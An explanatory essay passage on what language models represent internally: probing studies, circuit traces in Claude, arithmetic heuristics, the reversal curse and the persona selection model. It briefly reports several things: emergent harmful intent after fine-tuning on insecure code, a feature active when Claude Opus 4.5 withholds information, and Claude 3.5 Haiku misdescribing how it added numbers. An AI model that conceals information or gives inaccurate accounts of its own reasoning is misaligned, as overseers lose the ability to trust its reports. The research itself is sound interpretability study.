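Researchers can write down the process that generates Othello games or simulated orbits, but not the one that generates ordinary text. They can still test whether language models represent particular things that text depends on, such as where cities are, when songs came out or what a character in a story believes. Tests on base models bear most directly on the ideal-predictor argument, because anything found in a finished chatbot could come from its later training. However, some of the most detailed research on how a large model reaches its answers was done on a chatbot.

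### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and creative works. They recorded the models' internal activity at the last token of each name or headline, then trained linear probes to estimate its latitude and longitude, or its date, from that activity. On names and headlines not used in training, more complex probes were barely more accurate than the linear ones.

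The table gives the R² for the smallest and largest models, and two error rates for the largest model. The error for a name is the share of names that the probe places closer to that name's true position than it places the name itself, so guessing would give 50 percent.

| Names | R², 7 billion | R², 70 billion | Error (%) | Error with the whole region or period left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
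| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 | 7.1 | 16.4 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 | 12.1 | 18.8 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 26.2 | 43.3 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 18.2 | 20.0 |

A probe could succeed even if the model had no map, and the last column is a check against this. Suppose a model records only which country each place is in, with a separate internal feature for each country. A probe could learn from its training examples where France is and put every French town in the middle of it, so the geography would come from the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time (or one state, borough, century and so on) when training the probe, then tested it on the missing one.

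For places in the world, the error more than doubled when a country was left out, but it stayed far below chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space itself, since features for larger regions could produce the same pattern. When a New York borough was left out, the probes did only a little better than guessing.

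Some of the geography was in the input. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Earlier researchers had recovered rough coordinates for a few hundred well-known cities from word statistics alone. The definition of a world model used here excludes anything that an equally simple function could read from the input, so an R² of 0.91 is weaker evidence of a world model than it looks. Even so, it would be hard to explain the accuracy on tens of thousands of names by what such a function could read from the input.

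To check whether the models use this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons that track it. One neuron in the smallest model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences ending "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values, which changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. Setting a different neuron to zero raised the loss most in cases such as predicting the word "Europe" in a sentence about the oldest cities in Europe.

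So the model uses at least some neurons that track time and place. But these experiments didn't test whether moving a city on the internal map would make the model predict a different climate, language and set of neighbours. Such a test would be closer to the interventions on Othello boards. Gurnee and Tegmark also acknowledge that a map is only one ingredient of a model of how the world works.

The model's scale for dates may not be simple, either. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applies a different probe to the 7-billion-parameter model, using the same names. This probe searches for any smooth functions of the date that the activity encodes linearly, without assuming that the model stores the year itself. It finds several, which together trace a curve.

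### From Dallas to Austin

Predicting text often requires a model to combine facts as well as store them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, does this. They built a substitute model that approximates the original with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The trace describes the substitute, so they checked it by suppressing or activating features in Claude itself.

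In one test, Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that result, although they found that the model used shortcuts alongside the two-step route.

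The model also planned rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and they influenced words in the middle of that line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. The same kind of change had no effect at other positions in the line.

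Next-token training could produce this sort of planning. Rofin and colleagues showed, for squares on an Othello board, that the loss on later tokens can train a network to prepare information before it is needed. People who write rhyming verse often choose the rhyme first, so choosing it early could help a model predict their verse. But Anthropic had trained Claude on complete answers after pretraining, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

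Claude also used many of the same features in different languages. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the trace were active for all three. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language, but only if the new features were about four times as active as usual. A network that handled each language separately would have had to learn the concept of an opposite three times.

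These results show that the model sometimes works this way, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

### Adding without carrying

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This method gives the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

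The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, it helped the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where adding the usual interval to the starting time gave the next entry. This is good evidence that one mechanism can lower the loss in many contexts.

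In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied base models, so their results are more direct evidence of what pretraining produces. They gave Llama-3-8B and three other models problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for most of the model's success at any one operation. The researchers classified 91 percent of these neurons as implementing simple heuristics. For example, one neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of numbers in that range.

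They switched off neurons to confirm that the model uses these heuristics. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on matching problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. Switching off neurons that matched a particular problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of others. They repeated this test on training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every snapshot, so they found no sign that the model had ever relied on a different method.

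I think the two mechanisms are rather alike, though Claude's may look principled and Llama's like a set of tricks. A Llama neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 gives a rough size, as Claude's estimate does. If other neurons favour numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and one more overlapping range would single out 158. Each heuristic reflects a regularity that holds for many problems, and enough of them together can leave a single answer.

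Such a collection is far more compact than a table, which would need about half a million entries just for sums of 1,000 or less. But it isn't a general method of arithmetic. Llama-3-8B still made mistakes, usually because the matching heuristics gave the right answer too little support, and heuristics for small numbers may not work for numbers with twenty digits. Nikankin and colleagues point out that these models represent many multi-digit numbers as single tokens. A model that received each digit separately might learn something closer to the method taught in schools.

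This is a reason to be cautious about claims that accurate prediction requires a particular method. Anthropic's 2026 post *The persona selection model* argues, for example, that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding the algorithm for long multiplication. That is plausible for a worked solution, which sets out the algorithm's steps, but a predictor that only has to supply the answer can use any method that produces it.

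### Facts that work in one direction

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't reverse facts in this way. The study fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on invented facts about celebrities, each in 30 different wordings. The largest model could supply the name for a description 96.7 percent of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but never when they put the name first. In the second case, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

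The researchers found a similar asymmetry in facts that models had learned in ordinary training. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. Llama-1 base models were also much better at naming the parent, so later training can't be the whole explanation.

An ideal predictor wouldn't make this mistake. People vary the order in which they state things, so a sentence of the form "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely elsewhere, and ignoring this raises the loss. But the increase may be very small, because few texts introduce Tom Cruise's mother by name and leave the reader to work out who her son is.

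The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt, where models reverse it easily. A trained network has learned to use facts in its context flexibly, but training on a fact doesn't make that fact available in the same way. The universal predictor differs because it treats everything it has received as one long context.

The problem persists in more recent experiments. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on many facts in both directions and on a few in only one. Models trained on next-token prediction scored near 0 percent when asked to reverse those few. Training a model to restore missing names as well raised accuracy on invented celebrities to 45 percent. But the network's activity for a fact remained far from its activity for the reverse, and a linear probe couldn't tell whether a change in activity led from a fact to its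 reverse or to an unrelated fact. The network seemed to have stored the two directions as separate facts, though the researchers can't rule out a more complex link between them.

The next-token objective doesn't make the failure inevitable. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a pretrained billion-parameter model to succeed on half of their reversal tasks by changing only the fine-tuning data. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts from such data. According to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models fail because of the order of the words in training, not because they haven't learned what inverse relations such as parent and child mean.

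The gap has become much smaller in the largest models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that precedes it in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95 percent of the facts. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent when the question followed the order of the article and 74 percent when the question reversed it. When the model could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

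Models did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. I don't think this follows, because a model given the options can check each one in the direction it learned. If it has learned that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, it can pick Oasis from a list of bands without having learned a link from the club to the band. Reasoning might help in the same way, by generating candidates to check.

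The models also completed passages containing rare facts more easily than they recalled those facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-read articles and 99.5 percent of those from the most-read. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3 percent of the stored facts from the least-read articles and 84.6 percent of those from the most-read. Pretraining directly rewards completing a passage from an encyclopedia. These models therefore contain much accurate information about the world, but they can use it more easily when a question more closely resembles the text they learned it from.

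### Inferring who is writing

Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a predictor predicts better by inferring a writer's beliefs and goals from the text so far, because they influence what the writer writes next. The same reasoning applies to any trait that affects the words people choose.

Suppose a collection contains letters by British and American writers. If a letter mentions a "lift", its writer is probably British and will probably spell "colour" with a "u".

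A network could predict this without representing nationality, by associating "lift" directly with "colour". But if 50 words differ between the two countries, it would have to learn 2,450 such associations, from each word to each of the others. A network that estimates where the writer comes from needs only 50 links to that estimate and 50 links from it. So a predictor of limited size can save capacity by representing the writer, even if it could link any single pair of words directly. The chess network whose activity revealed the players' skill had learned a similar estimate.

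*The persona selection model* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to use archaic names for birds. The model then began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by stating that the United States has 38 states. If the network links both the bird names and the number of states to the period in which somebody is writing, changing its estimate of the period would change both. The effect appeared only after fine-tuning, so it is indirect evidence about pretraining, but the bird names alone are unlikely to have taught the model how many states there were.

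A person's beliefs are harder to represent than their nationality or period, because a predictor has to keep what is true separate from what the person thinks is true. The best tests are cases in which the two differ, because a model that treated everybody as fully informed would do just as well in all other cases.

Anthropic's post includes a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. At the end, David gives her a lukewarm reference. According to the post, completing the story requires modelling what Linda and David believe and want.

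However, this is the ideal-predictor argument again, and one story can't confirm it. The text states that there is something Linda doesn't know, and fictional rivals for a job often betray each other. A better test would change one detail, such as having David mention his application over lunch, and check whether the characters behave differently. The post mentions that models give bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles, which suggests that they can get the familiar versions right without working them out.

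### Choosing among characters

According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. The post's main proposal is that later training makes some of these characters more probable as the "Assistant" that answers users. When developers reward a reply, the network shifts towards the sort of character who would give it.

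For example, suppose a careful programmer and a careless one are equally likely at first. The careful one writes insecure code 10 percent of the time and the careless one 70 percent. After one example of insecure code, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the careless programmer. Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning to explain why models fine-tuned to write insecure code have also expressed a desire to harm people. If the user asks for insecure code, even a careful programmer might write it, so the example reveals little about the programmer's character. In experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts prevented the wider change in the models' behaviour.

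Only the claim about pretraining bears directly on the ideal-predictor argument, and there is some evidence for it. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* maps personas by the patterns of internal activity that go with them, and reports a direction that separates the Assistant and similar characters, such as helpful professionals, from other personas. Pushing a chatbot's activity away from the Assistant along this direction made it behave as if it were not an AI assistant. According to *The persona selection model*, the same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

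Features found in base models usually still work after later training, and chatbots use many of the same features for themselves and for characters in text. One feature was active both when Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reveal information it had and in stories about people who conceal their thoughts. This supports the view that later training builds on representations of people that the network already had. But Anthropic cautions that reused features may be easier to find than new ones.

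A chatbot and its base model can predict the same text differently, so it matters which one researchers test. Anthropic wrote a message in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and cut the message off just before the result. One task was a harmless calculation and the other was a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88 percent of the time, and with "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it favoured the outcome that led to the kind of task it tends to choose when given a choice. Its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50 percent.

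The base model's probabilities were right for a coin, but the chatbot's were not. Later training had changed the network's predictions even in a part of the conversation that the Assistant doesn't write. Results from chatbots, including the studies of capitals, rhymes and addition, can therefore show what a language model can compute, but not that training on text prediction alone would produce the same computation.

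### Whose beliefs?

A network can represent Linda's belief without sharing it. To complete her story well, it has to use the fact that David wants the job, which Linda doesn't know. Anthropic compares such characters to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs we can discuss although he isn't real. Whether the network has beliefs or goals of its own is a separate question. One view Anthropic considers is that the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals. Another is that it is an agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Anthropic doesn't think current evidence settles the question.

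Changing who is speaking is one way to test the distinction. An internal state that tracks a character's opinion should change when a character with a different opinion speaks. Information that the network uses regardless of who is speaking is a better candidate for something like a belief of its own. For example, a network might predict both a pilot's and a flat-earther's account of a flight from Sydney to Santiago. If it uses the same estimate of the flight time for both, that estimate doesn't track either character's opinion.

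You can't tell from an error alone whose it is. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not know any better. The same problem arises if we distinguish a network from the assistant it portrays, as we distinguish an actress from her character. When a chatbot miscounts the letters in "strawberry", Anthropic thinks the most likely explanation is that the underlying network can't count them, not that it is accurately portraying an assistant who can't.

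Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added two numbers. After the model answered that 36 plus 59 is 95, they asked how it got the result. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the trace for its answer contained the same features as before, with one path making a rough estimate and the other using a table of last digits. The reply was a good prediction of how a person would explain the sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add in a different way.
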